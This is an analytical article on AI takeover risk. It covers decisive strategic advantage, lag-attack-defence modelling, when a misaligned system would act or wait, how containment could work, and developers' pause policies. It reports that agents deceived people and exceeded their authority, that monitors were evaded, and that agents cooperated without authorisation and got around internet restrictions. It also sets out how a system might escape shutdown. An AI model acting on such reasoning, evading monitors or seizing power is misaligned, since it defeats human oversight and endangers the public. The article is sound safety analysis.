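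Christiano made an economic version of the objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary. New technologies normally spread because their owners can earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. A small group with better technology will also usually progress more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a project with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. With only a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spends $100 billion would need roughly a 100-fold increase. Christiano also thought that an economically dominant AI company was more likely to have governments confiscate its assets than to succeed in stealing theirs.

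One participant in the discussion replied that a takeover does not require most of the world's output. Control of the major armies might be enough, and stealing can be easier than producing. Another pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Critics answered that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which the AI advises one faction and somehow ends up in charge. If so, it is a mistake to count every army as being on the human side.

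But the Aztecs could not switch the Spaniards off. To avoid being shut down, a misaligned system would have to copy itself to other hardware, escape notice, or become so useful that nobody wanted to shut it down. Carlsmith finds obstacles to almost everything such a system would need. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and laboratories and factories are hard to hide. Whether hacking works depends on the defences of the time. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may still lose to a large organisation with good technology. But some of these obstacles will shrink as the economy automates, because an AI can take over a robotic factory more easily than one full of people. A system that would fail in one decade might therefore succeed in the next.

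### Whether to try

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, one of his reasons is that people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued resources strictly in proportion to their quantity would take that bet at anything better than even odds. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. An attempt might well have failed, but an AI with different goals might have considered the gamble worthwhile.

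A cautious system might still prefer to wait if its chance of success is rising, but its developer might discover the fault or replace the system first. Suppose the chance of success is 20% today and will be 60% in a year, and let *r* be the probability that either happens within the year. If success is worth 1 to the system and failure 0, acting now is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth (1 − *r*) × 0.6, ignoring anything the system gains from cooperating in the meantime. At *r* = 10%, waiting is worth 0.54, so the system waits. At *r* = 80%, waiting is worth 0.12, so the system does better to act now, although it will probably fail.

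So patience does not remove the danger, but it gives people time to find the fault. They will not learn much from the system's good behaviour in the meantime, because a system that leaves power alone when it is hard to get may act differently once it is easy. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He adds that power could become easy to get long after people start using the system, for example when other misaligned systems have thrown society into disorder.

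If there is only one lineage, a misaligned system probably has more reason to wait before attempting takeover. No rival is about to overtake it, so it has less reason to make an early, clumsy attempt that would alert everyone. Hubinger's argument about successors that share the system's goals also supports this conclusion.

### METR's examination of four developers

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. It wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

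METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active company investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The capability assessment drew on six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills an AI would most need for the covert preparation Bostrom describes.

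METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is evidence that current models are misaligned, but not yet evidence that they seek long-term power, as the takeover argument requires.

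METR also tested whether monitoring would work. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so monitors can read their equivalent of those notes. METR therefore judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. This safeguard would disappear if future models could do the same reasoning without writing it down.

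METR's more reassuring conclusion applies to a company that is already investigating, because a company can do little to shut down activity it doesn't know about. In the July attack, OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment by METR's definition, but their unauthorised cooperation went on for several days.

### Seizure of power by the people in control

A powerful AI system that does what its controllers want could also help them rule everyone else. Carlsmith leaves this case out of his estimate because the AI is not seeking power for its own ends. It is one of the outcomes that Barak calls concentration of power.

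| | Takeover by the system | Seizure of power by its controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goals win | The system's | Those of a person or small group |
| What goes wrong first | Training produces goals that nobody intended, and the developer misses them | The controllers want power, and nobody stops them |
| Effect of a more obedient model | Less likely | Possibly more likely |
| Effect of a close rival lineage | People may be able to use it against the system | Other people may be able to use it against the controllers |

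One lineage makes both easier because nobody else has a comparable system. The group in control could be small. KatjaGrace reports that Bostrom distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and a handful may control a project that thousands work on. In the past, those few would have needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to help or reveal the plan. Bostrom lists AI solutions to loyalty problems among the things that could widen a leading project's advantage.

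Better alignment makes a takeover by the system less likely, but it doesn't stop a chief executive or a president from giving the system a terrible order. A different precaution, requiring several people to approve dangerous instructions, would help with that, but not with a system that ignores instructions.

A human seizure of power can also lead to a misalignment catastrophe. Suppose a government uses a misaligned model to crush its opponents, and in the process abolishes the courts, newspapers and rival agencies that might have noticed something wrong with the model. If the model later turned on the government, few institutions would be left to resist it. Carlsmith lists empowering dictators as one way a misaligned system might gain influence.

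## How large a lead lets one system act before others can stop it

Even with several lineages, the leading system can take over if it disables its rivals before they can protect themselves. Its success depends on how far ahead it is, how long an attack takes and how long a defence takes. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this mathematically in a paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. An online copy was still labelled a draft in July 2026, and there seems to be no published version.

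### The lag-attack-defence model

The model has two AI systems that plan, seek power and can improve themselves. The leader attacks the laggard as soon as it can, and the laggard defends itself as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers any system that has not yet defended itself, and a completed defence stops every attack. Four lengths of time matter:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
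- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an attack takes to plan and carry out.
- Defence time (DT) is the same for a defence.

Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack at TT + AT. The laggard starts later by LT, so it can complete a defence at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

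TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

The same condition, written as LT > AT − DT, gives the lead the leader needs. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the leader needs a lead of more than 27 days. If a defence takes longer than an attack, any lead is enough.

Takeoff time cancels, which is surprising because so much of the debate about AI takeover is about how fast takeoff will be. It cancels partly because both systems have the same takeoff time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the constraints that keep aligned systems safe might also make them slightly less capable, which is called an "alignment tax". If this made an aligned laggard's takeoff ten days longer, the effect would be the same as adding ten days to the leader's lead.

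Another reason is that an attack in the model either certainly works or certainly fails, however capable the two systems are. Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered. In his example, a system takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, then only three more to become a strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead would become a strong superintelligence three months before its rival was driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter if the chance of winning depended on the two systems' relative capability.

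Whether attack or defence takes longer is uncertain, but the evidence, mostly from research on cybersecurity, tentatively favours defence. Suppose a system has ten unknown weaknesses, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. The attacker has a 90% chance of finding one that the defender has not fixed. If the defender has the resources to find nine of the ten, that chance falls to 10%. Attack is therefore easier when both sides invest little, but defence may be easier when both invest a lot.

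People could also start the defence early. If automated tools had been finding and fixing weaknesses for *H* days before the laggard began its own defence, and this saved the laggard *H* days of work, the leader would need a lead of more than AT − DT + *H*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should make itself more resilient in advance instead of relying on winning a race.

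### Turning the model into probabilities

Nobody knows how long the lag, attack and defence will last, but one can still estimate how likely each is to be the longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months, and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
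|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Possibly |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Possibly |

The leader wins whenever the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. The first four rows cover these cases and add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader can also win in the last two rows. For example, if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, the attack takes longest but still finishes a day before the defence.

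The other method gives each time a probability distribution. Suppose the three times are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 15 days and a standard deviation of 3 for the lag (LT), 30 and 3 for the attack time (AT), and 3 and 1 for the defence time (DT). The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This sum has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 9), or about 4.4. Zero is therefore about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.003. In the other example, with a mean lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the leader is almost certain to win.

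The 0.3% figure depends heavily on how narrow the distributions are. With the same means but standard deviations of 6 days for the lag and 12 for the attack, the leader's chance rises to about 19%. Nobody has observed an attack of this kind, so even the wider distributions are probably too narrow. Near the threshold, a small change in the lead also matters a lot. With the original distributions, raising the average lag from 15 days to 27 raises the leader's chance from 0.3% to 50%.

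### When the leader can choose not to attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next suppose that it attacks only if this has a higher expected utility than leaving the laggard alone. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, *V* the value it puts on winning, *F* the value of a failed attack and *N* the value of not attacking. It attacks if

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*

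or equivalently if *p* > (*N* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *F*).

Suppose winning is worth 1 to the leader and not attacking is worth 0.5. If a failed attack is worth 0, the leader attacks when its chance of winning is above 50%. If failure would bring retaliation severe enough to make it worth −9, the leader needs a chance above 95%, so it would hold back if it put its chances at 92%. If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. A leader that is already nearly satisfied also has less reason to attack. If not attacking is worth 0.95 and a failed attack is worth 0, it again needs a chance above 95%.

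Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack unless a failed attack carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. They expect the laggard to defend itself in almost every case, because an undefended system risks losing everything.

They then let either system attack or defend. If the laggard attacks and the leader defends, the laggard wins only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the leader's defence time (AT + LT < DT). With an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 20, a laggard 10 days behind could win, but one 15 days behind could not. They think this changes little and that the leader will still usually prefer to attack, because it faces a hostile rival after either a failed attack or a successful defence and so loses little by trying. That seems wrong if a failed attack brings heavy retaliation, which is when they expect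 deterrence to work.

#### Uncertainty about who leads

A system might not know whether it is ahead. Suppose it knows that the gap between the two systems is six months but puts a 50% chance on being the leader. If attacks and defences take days, the leader will almost certainly win. The system would therefore estimate its own chance of winning at about 50%, even if it is six months ahead. It might also be behind and about to be attacked, which makes defence more attractive.

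Uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is realistic, since public rankings leave out models that developers use only internally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest deliberately keeping AI systems in this uncertainty. However, political scientists often find that better information helps to prevent wars, because the two sides can more easily agree on a deal that reflects their strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems will not make such deals, since a laggard that makes concessions has no guarantee that the leader won't attack later anyway. If AI systems could bind themselves to agreements, secrecy might do more harm than good.

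#### More than two systems

A leader with several rivals has to beat all of them to end up as the only system left. It has to divide its resources among the attacks, so each may take longer, and it has to meet the condition AT < LT + DT for each rival. If it had an independent 92% chance of beating each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four would be about 72%.

The chances may be far from independent, though. If the rivals all run on similar software, one method of attack might work on all of them, and the leader's overall chance of success would stay close to 92%. More lineages make a single-system takeover harder only to the extent that their defences differ. The distance to the nearest rival matters most, because a leader that is a year ahead of four lineages but a week ahead of a fifth may be unable to stop the fifth from defending itself.

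Beating the other AI systems does not complete a takeover, because people still have armies and power stations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't apply their model to a contest between an AI and humanity, because lag time has no natural meaning for humans and overpowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Goldstein's later paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a bargaining model of war instead.

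### Converting months into capability

The same lead in months can mean a small or an enormous difference in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months and the second lineage follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
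| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by roughly four months in 2026. If AI systems took over AI research and capability began to double every month, the same lag would turn from a modest disadvantage into a very large one.

But a system with 16 times the capability does not have 16 times the power. The advantage depends largely on which measure of capability is doubling. If it is the length of the tasks a model can complete, a ratio of 2 means that the leader can do a two-day job when the system behind it can do a one-day job. That might make no difference in a conflict, or it might be decisive if finding a crucial weakness takes two days.

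Power also depends on how many copies each side can run and what those copies control. A system with twice its rival's capability but a tenth of the hardware may well be weaker overall. The leader might also face several rivals working together, or rivals backed by armies.

Economists who study conflict use *contest success functions*, which turn each side's resources into a probability of winning. In the simplest version, a side with resources *A* beats a side with resources *B* with probability *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). If capability were the only resource, a leader with 1.26 times its rival's capability would have a 56% chance of winning. A ratio of 2 would give 67%, and a ratio of 16 would give 94%. If the formula used the square of capability, a ratio of 2 would give 80%. Other versions use the difference between the two sides' resources instead of the ratio. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest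 adding functions like these to their model, but there is no evidence yet about which would suit a conflict between AI systems.

### Whether a lead lasts through a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress had no sudden jump. He started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times since that revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. A lead of 3 years should therefore be enough if progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months if it is 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology,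 and he put the chance that one project would get such an advantage at over 30%.

Kokotajlo rejected the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He argued that a project can use everyone's public ideas as well as its own secret ones. If there are 1,000 public ideas, a leader with 100 secret ones can use 1,100, and a rival with 10 secret ones can use 1,010. The leader is ahead even though it produced only a small share of all the ideas.

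The leading project would need to keep its ideas secret for long enough, which he thought was possible. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. An AI company can survive for years on investors' money without selling its best work. If the other projects formed a coalition to share their research, he said, the coalition would in effect be a single project that might gain the advantage itself.

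In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument because he had treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 a year, the lead is three years. If progress then speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 a year, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months.

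He compares the two projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents the case where every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

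A tenfold speed-up therefore cuts the lead a project needs from 30 years to 3, but it may also cut the lead a project has from 3 years to 0.3. In that case the project still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. Likewise, in the lag-attack-defence model, if the lag, the attack time and the defence time all become ten times shorter, the leader wins in the same cases as before. Faster progress helps the leader if attacks speed up more than the lag shrinks, or if capability grows so steeply that the outcome depends on the ratio between the systems' capabilities.

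Kokotajlo still thought that a short lead could be decisive when progress is fast, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. But he no longer claimed that a project would probably keep such a lead, unless it did a large share of the research itself. For example, he thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Leaks and spying might also speed up less than research does, because they depend on people, so he still considered a decisive advantage more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid change.

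This exception could become important if AI systems do most AI research. A developer whose own models produce most of its new ideas relies less on public research, so its lead would shrink less as progress sped up.

### Fast followers

However, a follower may not need to rediscover what the leader knows. Suppose a developer builds three generations of models, using each to build the next, and releases the third. A competitor with access to that model could use it to build a fourth, and could take the lead after building one generation instead of three.

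A competitor might get access to the model by paying to use it, training its own model on the outputs, or stealing the weights. OpenAI has claimed that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of its reasoning models, which competitors could otherwise use as training data.

The leader can protect itself by keeping its best model for its own use and selling a weaker or more specialised one. If automated research needs a lot of computing power, the leader could also limit how much each customer can use. These measures cost it revenue, but a company that expects its lead to become decisive might accept the loss. The objection is therefore strong against a developer that sells its best model to everyone and much weaker against one that keeps it internal, although theft can get around all of these protections.

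A competitor that steals the leader's weights closes the gap at once but does not add a lineage, because its model is a copy of the leader's, including any hidden goals. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a competitor that only trains its own model on the leader's outputs stays more independent, but that model would probably be less capable than a stolen one.

### RAND's model of economic leads

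A follower with an equally good AI model might still have fewer customers and fewer chips to run it on. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models a leader and a follower, which could be countries or groups of allies. It tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have.

These gaps affect one another. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. It also raises income, which pays for more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies technology and builds its own hardware, which narrows the gaps. When hardware is plentiful and better AI does not directly speed up AI progress, the lead fades if

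*a* × *b* > *c* × *e*

where *a* and *b* are the yearly rates at which the quality gap and the use gap would close by themselves, *c* is how strongly wider use improves quality, and *e* is how strongly better quality increases use. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *b* are both 0.25, *c* is 0.05 and *e* is 0.1. The left side is 0.0625 and the right side only 0.005, so the lead fades. In another, *a* and *b* are both 0.2 while *c* and *e* are both 0.9. The right side is then 0.81 against 0.04, and the lead grows even though the follower is copying quickly.

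Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it doesn't always protect the follower. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, it can expand faster than the follower can afford to. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article on the same work, uses DeepSeek to illustrate that more efficient training can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in use, and that it does not close the gap in infrastructure.

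Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. Each began with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which the leader had outside advantages. Those advantages then faded. The results below are for economies in which investment responds quickly to productivity.

| Head start | Lead fades | Leader's income is 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% |
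| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. Whether a lead lasted depended on how strongly its effects fed back into further progress. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, better AI directly sped up AI progress.

These percentages should not be read as forecasts, because the simulations are better evidence that self-reinforcing progress makes leads last than that such progress is likely. Sytsma drew the strength of that direct effect evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, where a positive number means that a lead in quality feeds on itself, so about five in eight runs assumed self-reinforcing progress. By that count, roughly four in five of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

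A follower seems less likely to recover if progress is self-reinforcing. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's access to chips and ability to expand, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in about 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of cases with it.

Economic dominance is not the same as takeover, and Sytsma, whose model leaves out misalignment, does not claim that a richer side could force the other to obey. Runs with self-reinforcing progress also took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, far longer than the days or weeks in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples. A country's lead also differs from a lineage's, because the United States could pull far ahead of China while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed within weeks of one another. A misaligned system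 at any of the three would then still have two close rivals.

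## How the size of the lead affects containing a misaligned leader

A long lead, like a monopoly, gives a developer time for safety work, which can make a misaligned leader less likely. But if that work fails, the leader is harder to stop because no rival is able to oppose its system.

The effects of a longer lead on alignment and containment can cancel out. Suppose that with a two-month lead, there is a 30% chance that the leading system is still misaligned when it becomes able to take over and, if it is, a 40% chance that people fail to contain it. The risk of takeover is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. With a twelve-month lead, the developer can do more safety work, so the chance of misalignment might fall to 15%. But no rival system can help with containment, so the chance that it fails might rise to 80%, and the risk is still 12%. Nobody knows the real numbers, which depend largely on what the developer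 does with its time and how quickly people can respond.

### The steps of containment

To contain a system that has started to act against people, somebody has to get through four steps:

1. *Detection.* Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. *Attribution.* Investigators work out which system is responsible, and that the cause is not a human hacker or an ordinary bug.
3. *Decision.* People with enough authority agree on what to do.
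4. *Response.* They shut the system down, remove any copies that have escaped and repair what it changed.

Containment works only if

detection time + attribution time + decision time + response time < takeover time

where takeover time runs from the system's first hostile act until people can no longer reverse the result. Suppose detection takes 10 days, attribution 5, decision 7 and response 8. The total is 30 days, which is quick enough to stop a takeover that needs 40. If the takeover needs only 20 days, even an instant response would come too late, because nobody decides anything until day 22. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's condition compares how fast two AI systems can attack and defend, whereas this one includes the time that people take.

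The steps can overlap. For example, a company may cut a data centre's internet connection before it knows which model caused the trouble. But a response usually has to wait for detection, which can be slow. OpenAI's agents were using their message board by 8 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, so detection and attribution may have taken almost two weeks. METR's findings on rogue deployments suggest that today's systems are harder to notice than to shut down, but a more capable system might also survive the response.

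### Where a close rival helps

A rival lineage at nearly the same level could speed up detection by checking the leader's work, but one two years behind might not understand what it was checking. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research organisation, included this kind of monitoring in "Plan A", a proposal it made in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan starts with a deal between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by the mid-2030s AIs about as capable as the best human experts would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people.

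The monitor also needs access to the leader's logs and training methods. In an ordinary commercial race, companies keep these secret from competitors, so a close rival can see only what the leader's system does in the outside world. It might notice an intrusion into its own servers, but not the leader's system tampering with the training of its successor. Plan A would require companies to publish their research and let each country audit the other's data centres. Without similar measures, a close rival helps less with detection than its capability suggests. Models from different lineages also tend to overlook the same things, which reduces the benefit further.

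An attack could be harder to attribute if four lineages are capable of it rather than one, because a misaligned system may be able to make it look like another company's work. A close rival can still help by examining the evidence. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. An equally good model from another developer would not have had that conflict of interest.

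If hospitals and banks can switch to a close rival's model, a government can order the leading model shut down without halting much of the economy. But a close rival also makes the leading company more reluctant to shut the model down voluntarily, because customers who switch may never come back.

A rival's capability probably matters more in the response. Turning off a data centre doesn't require an advanced AI, but finding copies of a misaligned AI that have escaped to other computers, and fixing the weaknesses they exploit, is much harder without a system about as good at hacking as they are.

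In the earlier example, a close rival might cut detection from 10 days to 5 and response from 8 to 4, but add 2 days to attribution. Containment would then take 23 days instead of 30. That would be fast enough to stop a takeover that needs 25 days, but not one that needs 5, because the decision alone takes 7. A rival can do little to speed up that decision, so governments and companies would have to agree in advance who may shut a system down and on what evidence.

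### Spending a lead

A developer can get some of the benefits of both a long lead and a short one by pausing to work on safety while competitors catch up. A leader 12 months ahead could pause for 9 months and then have a rival 3 months behind. In the example at the start, this might keep the chance of misalignment at 15% while reducing the chance that containment fails from 80% to 45%, which would lower the risk of takeover from 12% to about 7%.

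*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, contains an early version of this idea. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large enough lead over China to give up part of it, for instance by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion. He argued that a two-year lead would allow such a delay, but a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

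When the leader pauses, its rival is still 12 months behind, and the leader's researchers have had little time to study the new system. If that system can already take over, the pause begins at the most dangerous moment. The leader therefore has to pause while it can still control its system, but the earlier it pauses, the less its AIs can help with the research.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of advice for a responsible company that leads by 1 to 12 months. By default, the company would pause once its AIs were capable enough to automate both AI research and the continuing work on safety, provided that it could also align them. It would use the pause to make them trustworthy, then hand them most of the work of building their successors. It would wait that long because more capable AIs get more safety research done per month. If they make the research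 five times faster, a nine-month pause achieves as much as 45 months of work at the old speed. The company would accept some extra risk of losing control before the pause to get this benefit. The roadmap also recommends keeping part of the lead for after the handover, since the AIs in charge will need time to proceed carefully.

A company with an unusually large lead could also pause earlier. It would lose less of that lead by slowing down if its competitors mostly copy it. Suppose a third of a rival's progress comes from the leader's ideas and models. If the rival gets nothing new from the leader during a nine-month pause, it gains only six months. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing one would slow the other.

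A developer needs a lead before it can use one to slow down. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises an imaginary responsible developer to increase its capabilities aggressively until AI greatly accelerates AI research, and to use most of its safety budget up to that point for preparation. But any developer can use this argument to justify racing, whether or not it will later slow down.

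The roadmap also considers the opposite approach, in which a responsible leader stops improving its models and lets others overtake it. The leader could then put all its resources into safety, and its sacrifice would show governments that it was serious. But competitors might not use the safety methods it developed, and few chief executives would agree to the plan.

A lead may be too short even if the leader uses it well. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, because a clever misaligned system can hide its faults and researchers may have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. According to the roadmap, misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan.

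### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out what people might do with different amounts of time and political will. A fifth case, Plan E, describes what happens when there is almost no political will.

| Plan | Political will | Time and resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
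| B | The US government secures a delay | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to use its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company cares, with little support | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and no data can confirm them yet. They also don't isolate the effect of time, because governments and companies are both slower and more cautious under Plan A. A reckless company with three years to spare might do worse than a careful one with six months.

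Of the plans, Plan C most clearly depends on a company's lead over its competitors. The ten years in Plan A come from an agreement to slow down together, so they would be available even if the leading companies were tied. Greenblatt still concludes that safety efforts should mainly go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leadership of AI companies matter most.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on international cooperation and roughly a decade of delay. The project gives this plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens. His figure is about twice Greenblatt's, but it may cover more than AI takeover, so their actual disagreement may be smaller.

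### Whether a leader would slow down

Anthropic used to promise something close to Plan C. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's old policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced this with a more flexible approach. According to reports at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

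Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force a very costly pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

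The change may be smaller than it looks. An advocate of the new version writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the old version had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. But freedom to pause is much weaker than a promise to pause. With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as close as they were in 2026, a promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead would rarely apply to any of them.

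However, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down that summer without large leads. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models in September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training.

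So a narrow lead does not make a pause impossible. But these pauses followed security incidents, which gave both companies reasons to stop unrelated to their leads. The pauses were also short or partial, and because two of the three leading developers slowed down at about the same time, neither lost as much ground as it would have by slowing down alone. A company would find it much harder to decide to pause alone for nine months over a fault it suspects but cannot prove.

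### The case for a national lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It estimates that the lead was several months or more in May 2026. To extend the lead, Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on chip exports and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

Much of Anthropic's argument concerns military power and repression, but part is about safety. A close race with China would add to the pressure on companies to cut safety work, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks the United States would have more influence over Chinese safety practices from a position of strength. As evidence that those practices are worse, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations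 as of 2025. In one test using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But this test measures vulnerability to misuse and provides little evidence about whether the models have goals of their own.

A national lead would remove only part of the competitive pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be racing each other, and each could lose its position if it slowed down alone. The US government would have to make them all slow down together, which is roughly Greenblatt's Plan B. *2028* describes a growing lead that gives democracies time to set rules, but it does not propose using that lead to slow down. Anthropic would benefit commercially from several of the policies it recommends, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad.

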